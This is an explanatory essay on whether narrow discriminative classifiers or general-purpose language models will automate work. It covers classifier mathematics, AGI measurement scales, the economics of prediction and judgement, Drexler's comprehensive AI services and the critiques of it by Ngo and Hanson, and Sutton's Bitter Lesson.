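# Narrow Discriminative Models and General-Purpose AI as Routes to Automation

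## What the two kinds of model are and what the dispute is about

A discriminative model is a machine-learning model that maps an input to a label or a number, for example a chest scan to a diagnosis or a card payment to a fraud score. Most commercial machine learning in the 2010s used these models, and companies usually built one per task. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text and code, and each can do many unrelated tasks on instruction without being rebuilt for each one.

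People who study automation disagree about whether narrow discriminative models or general-purpose AI will automate the work that humans still do. They also disagree about whether progress in discriminative models leads toward general intelligence, roughly the ability to perform, or quickly learn, a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Both disputes are harder to follow because people often use "discriminative" and "general-purpose" as opposites, when the first describes what a model learns in training and the second describes the range of tasks it can do.

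### Two ways to reach the same probability

Write x for the input and y for the label. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, or else only the boundary between the classes. A generative model learns the distribution of the data itself: either p(x) or, where the data carry labels, p(x,y), the probability that a given input and a given label occur together. It can produce new examples. It can also classify, because Bayes' rule turns the joint probability into the conditional one:

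p(y|x) = p(x,y) / p(x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, explains the difference between discriminative and generative models with photographs of cats and dogs. If every dog in the training photographs wears a collar and no cat does, a discriminative model can tell them apart by the collar alone and may hold almost no other information about either animal. A generative model has to capture what dogs and cats look like well enough that someone could use it to draw a dog.

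To illustrate the arithmetic of a spam filter with invented numbers, suppose a company has sorted 1,000 emails by hand and looks at a single feature, whether each email contains the word "prize".

| | Contains "prize" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Legitimate | 12 | 588 | 600 |

The direct way is to look only at the emails that contain the word. Of these 132 emails, 120 are spam, so p(spam | "prize") is 120/132, or about 0.91. Logistic regression, the textbook discriminative classifier, gets the same number by computing a score z = wx + b, where x is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, and converting the score to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weight w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. On these counts, training gives w ≈ 3.04 and b ≈ −0.74, so an email with the word has z ≈ 2.30 and a spam probability of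 about 0.91.

The generative approach starts from how each kind of email is produced. Spam makes up 0.4 of the mail and contains "prize" with probability 0.30. Legitimate mail makes up 0.6 and contains it with probability 0.02. The joint probabilities are 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 and 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, and Bayes' rule gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.012), which is again 0.91. Unlike logistic regression, this model also learns how common the word is overall and how to imitate either kind of email, though only in whether it contains that word.

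The two routes must give the same answer with one word, but they differ with thousands of words because nobody has enough email to count every combination. Naive Bayes, which *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes as an early and widely used generative approach to text, avoids this problem by assuming that words occur independently of one another within each class, so it can multiply their probabilities. Suppose that "winner" occurs in exactly the same emails as "prize". The second word adds no information, so the right answer is still 0.91. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and returns 0.993, while logistic regression can split the weight between the two words and stay at 0.91. Jurafsky and Martin say that logistic regression generally works better on larger datasets because it is more robust to correlated features.

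### Little data and much data

Around 2000, most researchers thought discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable to generative ones. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had argued that one should solve the classification problem directly rather than solve a harder, more general problem first. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested that belief by comparing logistic regression with naive Bayes. Both methods draw a linear boundary between the classes and differ only in how they fit it, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training objective.

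With unlimited data, logistic regression can do no worse than naive Bayes. Its error converges to that of the best linear classifier there is, and naive Bayes, being a linear classifier too, cannot beat the best one. With limited data the picture changes. For n features and m training examples, Ng and Jordan bound the error of logistic regression by

error(m) ≤ error(∞) + O(√((n/m) log(m/n)))

so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to n. Naive Bayes estimates each of its parameters by simple counting. Counts settle quickly, and the number of examples needed to get all of them nearly right at once grows only with log n. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the requirement of logistic regression by a thousand and merely doubles that of naive Bayes. There is a condition attached. Small errors in the parameters must rarely flip a prediction, which holds, for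 instance, when the features really are independent and a fixed share of them carries information about the label.

The theory therefore predicts that naive Bayes should do better at first and logistic regression should overtake it as training examples accumulate. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data, and found this pattern in most of them. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on small datasets that may not have had enough examples for it to do so.

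It is less clear how much of this applies to modern systems. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, point out that the original analysis assumes that training directly minimises the number of mistakes, which is impractical. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They did 2,835 training runs from scratch on nine text-classification datasets, using three model sizes and from 128 examples to the full data. Among one-layer models, only the discriminative one kept improving as data grew, and the generative ones never had the early lead that the old result suggests. Among twelve-layer models, the generative ones did lead when examples were scarce. But with plentiful data, a model trained to fill in masked words, which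 Kasa and colleagues class as "pseudo-generative", did best on all nine datasets, ahead of the discriminative one.

The rule that plentiful data favours discriminative training is a theorem about linear classifiers and does not necessarily hold for other models. The idea that learning about the inputs themselves can make up for a shortage of labels has held up better, at least for larger models. This matters for automation because many workplaces have plenty of documents but very few labelled ones.

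### Objective and breadth

Models differ in breadth as well as in training objective. A specialised, or narrow, model handles one task or a small family of tasks, while a general-purpose model handles many unrelated ones. All four combinations of training objective and breadth exist.

| | Specialised | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | Fraud scores, tumour detectors, toxicity filters | Contrastive image-text models such as CLIP, within the range of visual classification |
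| Generative | Naive Bayes spam filters, image generators, language models trained only on news | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |

In most arguments about "discriminative versus generative AI", people compare the top left cell with the bottom right one. Models in those cells differ in both objective and breadth, and usually in the amount of training data too. If ChatGPT outperforms a fraud classifier, or the other way round, we can't tell from the result alone which difference was responsible.

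The top right cell has the fewest examples. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, can sort images into categories that a user names in words, but it cannot draft a letter. The cell is sparse partly because developers usually build a discriminative model by collecting labelled examples of one task and training the model to imitate them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, said this method had produced "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Researchers had tried to broaden it by training one model on many labelled tasks together, but the two most ambitious attempts had reached 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective, and labelling data for thousands was impractical.

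Neither line in the grid is perfectly sharp. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) shows that logistic regression can count as a special case of naive Bayes and concludes that the usual definitions allow the families to overlap. Breadth is a matter of degree. A foundation model, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt it, may cover only one domain, such as medical images. BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in masked words, was trained broadly, but most of its uses are narrow because engineers typically fine-tune it (train it further on data from one task) into a classifier.

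### Why a language model is a classifier too

The grid correctly puts ChatGPT in the generative row, though a language model is also a classifier at each step.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Radford and colleagues start from the standard way of writing the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

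p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor has the form p(y|x), where the input x is the text so far and the label y is the next token. The number of classes is the size of the vocabulary, which was 50,257 in GPT-2. The network computes one score per token, and the softmax function, the many-class version of the formula in the spam filter, turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Logistic regression with many classes has the same output and loss. Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Modeling*, university lecture notes, that next-token prediction can count as a classification task.

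The product of the factors, though, is p(x), the distribution of text itself, which makes the model generative in the strict sense. It produces text by sampling a token, appending it to the input and repeating.

Radford and colleagues offered an explanation of why a model trained on next-token prediction can be general. A single-task system models p(output | input), while a general system has to model p(output | input, task). In language, the task can be part of the input, as in "Translate to French". The web also contains many tasks that people happen to have carried out in writing, such as a sentence that quotes a French phrase and gives its English meaning. A model that predicts such passages well has to do some translating. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks in this way, then tested the idea with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was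 trained on about 8 million web documents. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples made for that test. Today's models score far higher, but their training still begins with next-token prediction.

Ordinary classification then becomes a special case of next-token prediction. In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe judging a sentence's sentiment by adding "The sentiment of this sentence is" after it and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Changing the added text turns the same method into a spam filter.

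The most general AI systems that exist are built out of a classifier, so the claim that classifiers cannot lead to general systems is false if it refers to the formal definition of a classifier. The serious version of the claim is about narrow labels and narrow data, and GPT-2 differs from a spam filter in both. A spam filter chooses between two labels and is trained on one kind of judgement, whereas a next-token predictor like GPT-2 can produce any text by chaining its predictions, and its training data includes nearly every kind of judgement that people write down.

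### Measuring breadth

Judging whether a line of research leads toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires some measure of generality. A widely discussed proposal is *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind. Its table rates systems by performance, meaning how well they do compared with people who have the relevant skill, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks over which they reach that standard.

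| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Human-in-the-loop computing such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent (at least 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Toxicity detectors, Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
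| 3: Expert (at least 90th percentile) | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (at least 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman (better than all humans) | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

The general column describes the models of September 2023. Those models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were rated Emerging because a system must perform at a given level on most tasks to be assigned it. Models have improved greatly since then, so "not yet achieved" is no guide to their current level.

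The narrow column of Morris and colleagues' scale includes both discriminative models, such as toxicity detectors, and the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not by the process behind it, so the training objective doesn't affect the rating. Narrow systems can be rated as high as superhuman. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms every human at its task, though the scale classes it as narrow, as it does a spelling checker.

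Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality instead of the two columns in the 2023 table. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that the earlier table treats generality as all or nothing. Other measures replace grades with a profile of scores across different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score models on ten cognitive domains against the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with very uneven results across domains. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would compare a system's score with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished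 secondary school. This is a less demanding standard than the skilled adults used in the 2023 table, so percentiles on the two scales are not equivalent.

A fraud classifier would do badly on all of these measures, however accurate it became. Work on fraud classifiers may still contribute to general intelligence, since the measures assess only the finished system, not whether the methods, data or money behind it help somebody build a broader one.

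### Tasks, jobs and two kinds of error

Morris and colleagues distinguish the ability to replace labour from actual replacement, which may not happen for legal, ethical or social reasons. A definition of automation also needs to specify what is replaced.

A job is made up of several tasks. An insurance clerk might spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week sorting claims, and the rest phoning claimants, investigating disputed cases and answering for the decisions. A classifier that sorts every claim correctly would automate 30% of this job. Seven clerks could then do the work of ten if the number of claims stayed the same, but the firm might keep all ten if faster sorting brought in more business. A model's ability to do a task is therefore only weak evidence of how it will affect employment.

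A classifier often automates only part of a task because of the kinds of mistake it makes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. In the spam example, a filter that flags every email containing "prize" has a sensitivity of 120/400, or 30%, and a specificity of 588/600, or 98%. Most classifiers return a probability, and their users choose the threshold above which to act. A lower threshold catches more true cases but usually raises more false alarms.

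How far a user can trust a positive result depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a screening test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 100 of the 10,000 people tested are ill. The test flags 90 of the ill and 495 of the healthy, so only about 15% of those it flags have the disease. It clears the other 9,415 people, ten of them wrongly. A hospital would be reckless to treat patients on a positive result alone. But if it can accept ten missed cases, it might well let the machine clear the negatives without review and send the other 585 people to a doctor. The machine would then handle 94% of the cases, even though it isn't accurate enough to diagnose the people it flags.

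### Two questions and three views

The dispute involves two questions. The first is economic, and asks whether specialised models, many of them discriminative, or general-purpose models do the work when a new sector is automated. The second is whether progress in narrow discriminative models leads toward general intelligence or is a separate line of research. Answering one question does not answer the other. Thousands of separate classifiers could automate much office work without bringing general intelligence any nearer. It is also possible that general-purpose models will do all the automating but that their development depended a good deal on earlier work on classifiers, which is where the next-token predictor gets its output layer and loss function.

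Two of the three main views concern the economic question. One is that automation proceeds sector by sector, as firms build a specialised system for each task that is worth the effort. The rival view is that general-purpose models make most of those systems unnecessary, because one model that takes instructions can do the work of many that each need their own data and engineers. The third view is that skill at a narrow task is little evidence of general intelligence. Its best-known advocate is the AI researcher François Chollet. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argues that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Someone who accepts this argument could hold either of the economic views.

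## The view that many specialised systems will automate work sector by sector

People who expect specialised systems to do most of the automating usually start from how businesses use classifiers. A classifier supplies one missing fact at a time, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, and firms need a great many such facts. *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), a business book by three economists at the University of Toronto, built an economic theory on this observation. Eric Drexler, a technologist known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a similar view from software engineering, and the economist Robin Hanson did so from the economics of innovation and of firms.

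### Prediction as a cheap input

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe machine learning as a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using available data to fill in missing information, which includes classifying a scan or translating a sentence as well as forecasting sales. When the price of something falls, people use more of it and find new uses for it. Cheap arithmetic first helped accountants, and later let computers handle pictures, mail and music, which few people had thought of as arithmetic problems.

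Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to a personnel department. Recruiting becomes predicting which applicants will do the job best, promotion becomes predicting who will do well at a higher level, and retention becomes predicting which good employees are about to leave. A firm that thinks this way looks for prediction problems in its work, gathers data on each one and builds or buys a model for it. The sector changes as its firms do this for one problem after another.

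The three economists argue that machine learning improves prediction, which is one aspect of intelligence, but cannot replace human thought as a whole. They do not see this improvement as a step toward general intelligence.

### A decision taken apart

Prediction is useful only because it feeds into a decision, which also requires someone to collect data, judge how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and act. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) illustrates this with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that the payment is for $100 and the bank values the four possible outcomes as follows.

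| | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | gains $2 in fees | loses $100 |
| Refuse | loses $8 in customer goodwill | loses nothing |

A classifier uses data on this payment and earlier ones to estimate p, the probability of fraud. Approving the payment is worth 2(1 − p) − 100p dollars on average and refusing it is worth −8(1 − p), so the bank should approve whenever p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If a manager decides that refusing an honest customer costs $28 instead of $8, the cut-off rises to 23%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Economists call the work of setting the four dollar figures judgement.

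Once the bank has written those figures down, software can make the whole decision, millions of times a day. Some decisions can't be automated this way. A doctor considering a biopsy for a frail patient may have to weigh the outcomes afresh each time, and would then still have to make the decision even with a better prediction.

The economists also claim that better prediction makes judgement more valuable. Another example with invented numbers illustrates their formal model. A tourist chooses between a museum, worth 6 in any weather, and a hike, worth 10 if they enjoy it and 0 if they don't. Sun and rain are equally likely. The tourist has never hiked, and has a 50% chance of enjoying it in the sun and, independently, a 50% chance of enjoying it in the rain.

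| Average value of the day | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist has not worked out their tastes | 6 | 6 |
| Tourist has worked out their tastes | 7 | 8 |

In the top row, the hike is worth 5 on average whatever the weather, so the tourist goes to the museum, which is worth 6, and the forecast is useless. A tourist who knows their tastes but not the weather hikes only if they would enjoy it in both sun and rain. This has a one in four chance, so the average value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With a forecast as well, they hike whenever they would enjoy it in that day's weather, which raises the average to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Self-knowledge therefore adds 1 without the forecast and 2 with it.

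The result has a limit if working out one's tastes takes time. A forecast then also spares the tourist from thinking about weather that isn't coming, and this benefit shrinks as the tourist thinks faster. Agrawal and colleagues prove that beyond a certain speed, further improvements in judgement lower the value of prediction.

### Why sectors would change at different speeds

If judgement, data and action matter as much as prediction does, an accurate model will transform one sector and barely change another. Rio Tinto has iron-ore mines in Australia's Pilbara region, more than 1,000 miles from the nearest major city, where drivers are unusually expensive. It first had people drive its trucks by remote control from Perth, and in 2016 it deployed dozens of self-driving trucks. According to Agrawal and colleagues, predicting hazards was the last obstacle, because the right response to each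 hazard was already clear and the site produced few surprises. In law, by contrast, software from Kira Systems finds the relevant clauses in a contract in a fraction of the time a lawyer needs, but regulation requires a lawyer to make the decisions. The software may even increase demand for lawyers if cheaper contract review leads clients to ask for more of it.

The economists looked at several hundred AI start-ups that went through a programme at their university, and found very few whose products would unambiguously replace labour. This is weak evidence about the effects of AI, because founders have reasons to describe their products as helpful to workers, and the start-ups predate ChatGPT.

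*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* also argues that people keep the decisions that arise in situations that are neither very common nor very rare. In common situations, the firm knows the best response and can program it. In the rarest ones, nobody can tell what is going on, so the firm uses a default rule, which a machine can apply as well as a person can. In between, a model can recognise the situation, but nobody has yet worked out the right response. Better prediction adds situations to this middle group, but it can also remove some, because people's decisions leave records from which the firm can learn what to program. The number of human decisions could therefore rise or fall as models improve.

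### Redesigning the work around the prediction

*Power and Prediction* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) tries to explain why AI had changed little by 2022. It calls the present "the Between Times", when people have seen what the technology can do but have not widely adopted it. Most firms had bought what the book calls point solutions, which add a better prediction to an existing way of working. Goldfarb (2022), in slides on the book, says that the transformational opportunities lie in system-level solutions, which reorganise the work. AI makes this possible because it separates prediction from the rest of the decision, which can change who decides.

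London's taxis show the difference between a point solution and a system-level solution. To earn a licence, drivers spent two to four years learning every address in the city and the shortest route between any two of them. A navigation app can now predict that route for anyone with a phone. The app would have been a point solution in a licensed cab, where it would have saved the driver some effort. Ride-hailing companies instead built a new kind of taxi business around drivers who had never studied the map. *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025) still uses Uber as an example of a system-level solution, and Agrawal still holds that only people can weigh values and trade-offs.

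Goldfarb and Gans have since dropped part of the task-by-task reasoning. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a worker has three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. Dividing the day evenly yields 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. If a machine does one task at quality q, the worker can spend half the day on each of the others, and the result is q/4. Ignoring its cost, the machine is worth using once q exceeds 4/27, or about 0.15, which is less than half the worker's quality on that task. For the second task, q has to exceed 0.25. For the third, it has to exceed 1, because the worker could otherwise spend the whole day on that task.

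The example is simpler than the model in the paper but has the same mechanism, which Gans and Goldfarb call "focus". Automating one task changes the return to automating the next. Firms may therefore have to automate several tasks together or none, and adding up the tasks that AI could do will overstate how many workers it displaces. These are reasons to study the whole job, even though the theory began by dividing jobs into separate predictions.

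In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) conclude that the last stretch of automation is slow even where the economy ends up fully automated, a pace that also fits the sector-by-sector view. In their model, the data that firms accumulate improve the tasks already automated and allow new ones to be automated. The early path depends on how much data from one task help with another. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, it could halve between year 10 and year 20, then take until year 40 to halve again.

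### Can machines predict judgement too?

The economists' theory reserves judgement for people, but that boundary is hard to defend. By their own account, developers of self-driving cars recorded human drivers and trained a model to predict what a driver would do. Such a model also learns the driver's judgement. Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, raised the general point in a comment on their work, and Goldfarb accepts it. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a 2026 interview by the podcast Justified Posteriors, he says that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgement, which leaves people to judge at a higher level. He sees three practical limits: there may never be enough data on some judgements, tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened after a different choice. Even in the extreme case, machines working for people still need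 to find out what people want.

That leaves much less work for people than the 2018 book did. The remaining work might still employ many people for a while, because an organisation's goals are often unwritten and its members disagree about them. But this argument now depends on how slowly organisations change, rather than on a difference in kind between what machines and people can do.

Goldfarb also says that he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. *Prediction Machines* advised firms to identify their prediction problems, and he concedes that people no longer think about using AI in that way. He thinks the neglected part of the book was its point that people find unplanned uses for a cheap input.

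This concession matters more for the choice between specialised and general-purpose models than Goldfarb suggests. The theory of cheap prediction still explains why adoption is uneven, but it gives no reason to expect that each sector will need its own model. If one model can predict the next line of a contract, a program and a medical letter, prediction has become cheap in three sectors at once, and a firm in any of them can use the model before collecting its own data.

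Goldfarb describes a man who runs AI at a large healthcare organisation. He used to build tools, but now hears pitches from 20 or more vendors a week and picks one or two. Healthcare therefore has a crowded market in specialised products, but many of them could be running on the same few general-purpose models, so the story fits either view.

### Drexler's services model

Unlike the economists, who leave general intelligence out of their theory, Drexler (2019) tries to build it out of specialised parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI is a growing collection of systems that each perform a task for a client, either a person or another program. A self-driving car, for example, relies on separate services for perception, planning and guidance. Drexler objects to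 the habit of picturing advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals.

Much of Drexler's argument depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for how well it learns and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. In humans the two go together, so we use one word for both. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who has taken a drug that prevents them from forming long-term memories. The scientist can still solve problems, and we would still call them intelligent. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence on purpose when they train a system, freeze it and release a version that need not learn anything. They can then collect the experience of thousands of copies, train a better version in one place and distribute it as a download.

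A deployed system therefore needs only the skills for its own job, not the ability to acquire every skill, and Drexler expects different jobs to call for different skills. He lists translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy among the services that developers could build as substantially distinct systems. He argues that there is little reason to give a translation service the machinery for developing new AI, and that training a system intensively for one task concentrates its resources on that task. A translation system might benefit from knowing psychology, history and geophysics, and it would still be specialised in his sense if it used this knowledge only to translate.

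Broad ability comes from combining specialised services. A high-level service calls on narrower ones, as most large software systems already do, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler suggests matching requests with services at scale by representing both as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. A request would go to the nearest service or, if no suitable one is near, to the services that develop new ones.

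That last step is meant to make the collection complete. For example, a port might want software to read handwritten customs forms when no such service exists. One system interprets the request and asks which languages the forms are in. Another proposes a design, others train and test a model, and another monitors the model in use and triggers an upgrade when errors accumulate. The port gets its service without any single system having to be good at everything. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so by his definition the collection as a whole has it.

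He supports this with a short deduction. Suppose that AI can gradually automate every human task. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing training algorithms, benchmarks and chips. So AI can gradually automate AI research, and because these tasks are only loosely connected, none of them requires a universal researcher. The deduction is valid, but its first premise already assumes most of the conclusion, since specialised systems that can automate every task can also automate research. Someone who doubts that they can handle unfamiliar problems will doubt it most about research. The argument also shows only that a single general agent is unnecessary, which leaves open whether one would be cheaper or better.

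### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed the second of these points within days of the report's publication. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) criticises Drexler's report but agrees with much of its forecast. Ngo found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He thought deep learning might keep succeeding wherever there was plenty of training data, without learning to reason in general. A system could then imitate lawyers from court documents, and replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

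His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. He gives several reasons for the second claim, which directly concerns automation.

Many tasks do not divide cleanly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service could handle the understanding while another did the writing. He accepts that an advanced system may well have distinct parts, but he objects to parts whose roles and connections people have specified, or can at least understand. He thinks engineers do better when they let training determine the structure.

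He adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once and merge the services, and more efficient still if the merged system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. That system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. Even if developers kept the services separate, some system would have to choose and combine them for each new task. It would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to plan over long periods, which would make it the kind of general agent that Drexler wanted to do without.

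The point about shared faculties has held up best. Reading a contract and answering a customer both require an understanding of language, and developers now train one model to understand language for both tasks. Ngo's guess about the order of events looks weaker, because general-purpose language models arrived before specialised systems had replaced most lawyers, or most members of any other profession he had in mind. He had expected services for separate professions to spread before general systems arrived.

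### Drexler's reassessment

Drexler revisited his report four years later, when GPT-4 was new. He acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had turned out differently. One model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. In 2019 he had argued that building a single system with so many functions would be harder than building separate services. He now thought that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

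He still held that the abstract model fitted the facts. Developers adapt general models to particular roles through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, which makes them better, cheaper and more reliable in those roles. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. He also expected that the best general-purpose systems would use several models even for language tasks, and that the most versatile services would coordinate other models.

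This defence succeeds partly because Drexler defines a service by what it does and leaves open how it works. A translation service is still a translation service whether it runs on a purpose-built translator or a general-purpose model. Ngo complained in 2019 that the notion of a service was fuzzy, and the fuzziness matters here because Drexler's model can be read as making two claims. It has done well as a claim about how people organise AI systems, with different components in different roles, but the claim that each role needs a separately developed model failed for language, the medium of most office work.

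### Hanson on lumpiness

Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that progress usually comes from many small advances in many places, and seldom from one huge advance that puts a single project far ahead of everyone else. He therefore thought it unlikely that one small AI system would suddenly improve itself until it could take over the world. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a review of Drexler's report, he recognises a related argument about how many tasks one system must handle together to avoid losing a lot of efficiency by splitting them up.

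Hanson approaches the question through the history of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a monopoly in each industry, and then a few giant firms running the whole economy. Economists have since studied when firms make things themselves and when they buy them from other firms. Making something in-house tends to be better when the work must be closely coordinated with the firm's central choices, or when it is hard to write a workable contract. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thinks that people who expect one giant AI system are repeating Marx and Engels's mistake, and that new programmers make a similar one when they underestimate how much structure large software needs.

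Hanson's critics answer that machine learning differs from ordinary software in this respect. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, argued that deep learning had shown, in vision and language, that training one system end to end works better than assembling it from designed parts. He expected a set of services to come first and a single general agent to outperform it at most tasks later. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that systems of much wider scope will need more.

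Both could be right, since a single product can have a lot of structure that nobody designed. The comparison with firms has a more serious weakness. A growing firm has to hire, supervise and motivate more people, and the cost of this helps to limit its size. A trained model has no staff to manage, and its developer can sell the same model to a bank and a hospital. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued against both Drexler and Hanson on grounds of cost.

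*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how lumpy work is for AI. It models a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in a row without a person in between. The paper finds that the steps AI performs tend to occur in such chains. A step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours already have, and AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. A specialised tool that handles one isolated step is therefore at a disadvantage, because somebody has to hand it the work and take the result back. These chains are still far smaller than the lumps Hanson was arguing about, since each lies within a single job. A firm could automate a chain with one general-purpose model or with a product made for that trade.

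## The view that general-purpose models will replace specialised ones

Supporters of the rival economic view expect one model, trained on a vast range of data, to take over most of the work that firms now build separate systems to do. They often cite the history of AI research, especially Rich Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

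### The bitter lesson

Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on what researchers know about a problem. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so in a little more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have massively more of it.
2. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from more computation.
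3. Search and learning go on improving as computation grows.
4. So systems that rely on search and learning eventually overtake systems that rely on built-in knowledge.

Sutton supports the second and third premises with four cases. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that learn almost everything from images.

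Four cases are not many, and Sutton chose them, but they cover much of what AI researchers worked on for decades. All four also have plenty of data, since chess and Go programs can generate their own practice games, and speech and vision systems can learn from the many recordings and photographs available. The third premise is about computation, and it is less clear what happens when a task has little data to learn from.

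A bigger problem with using the essay to support this view is that Sutton is writing about general methods, not general models. The program that beat Kasparov could not play Go, and a speech recogniser can't label a photograph. A fraud classifier that learns from a hundred million payments, with hardly any hand-written rules, follows Sutton's advice. The essay does count against engineers deciding in advance how to divide a problem into parts, and so against the designed services that Drexler pictured in 2019. To use it against narrow models that learn, one must also assume that computation used on one model for many tasks achieves more than the same computation used on many models for one task each.

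*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an online essay that criticises economists' picture of AI, asserts this premise outright. It says that every few months somebody announces a specialised system that beats the leading general models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and that a few months later the next general model overtakes it while also improving at everything else. The essay admits a few exceptions, such as Go, but gives no test scores. Checking whether the pattern holds requires direct comparisons on the same task.

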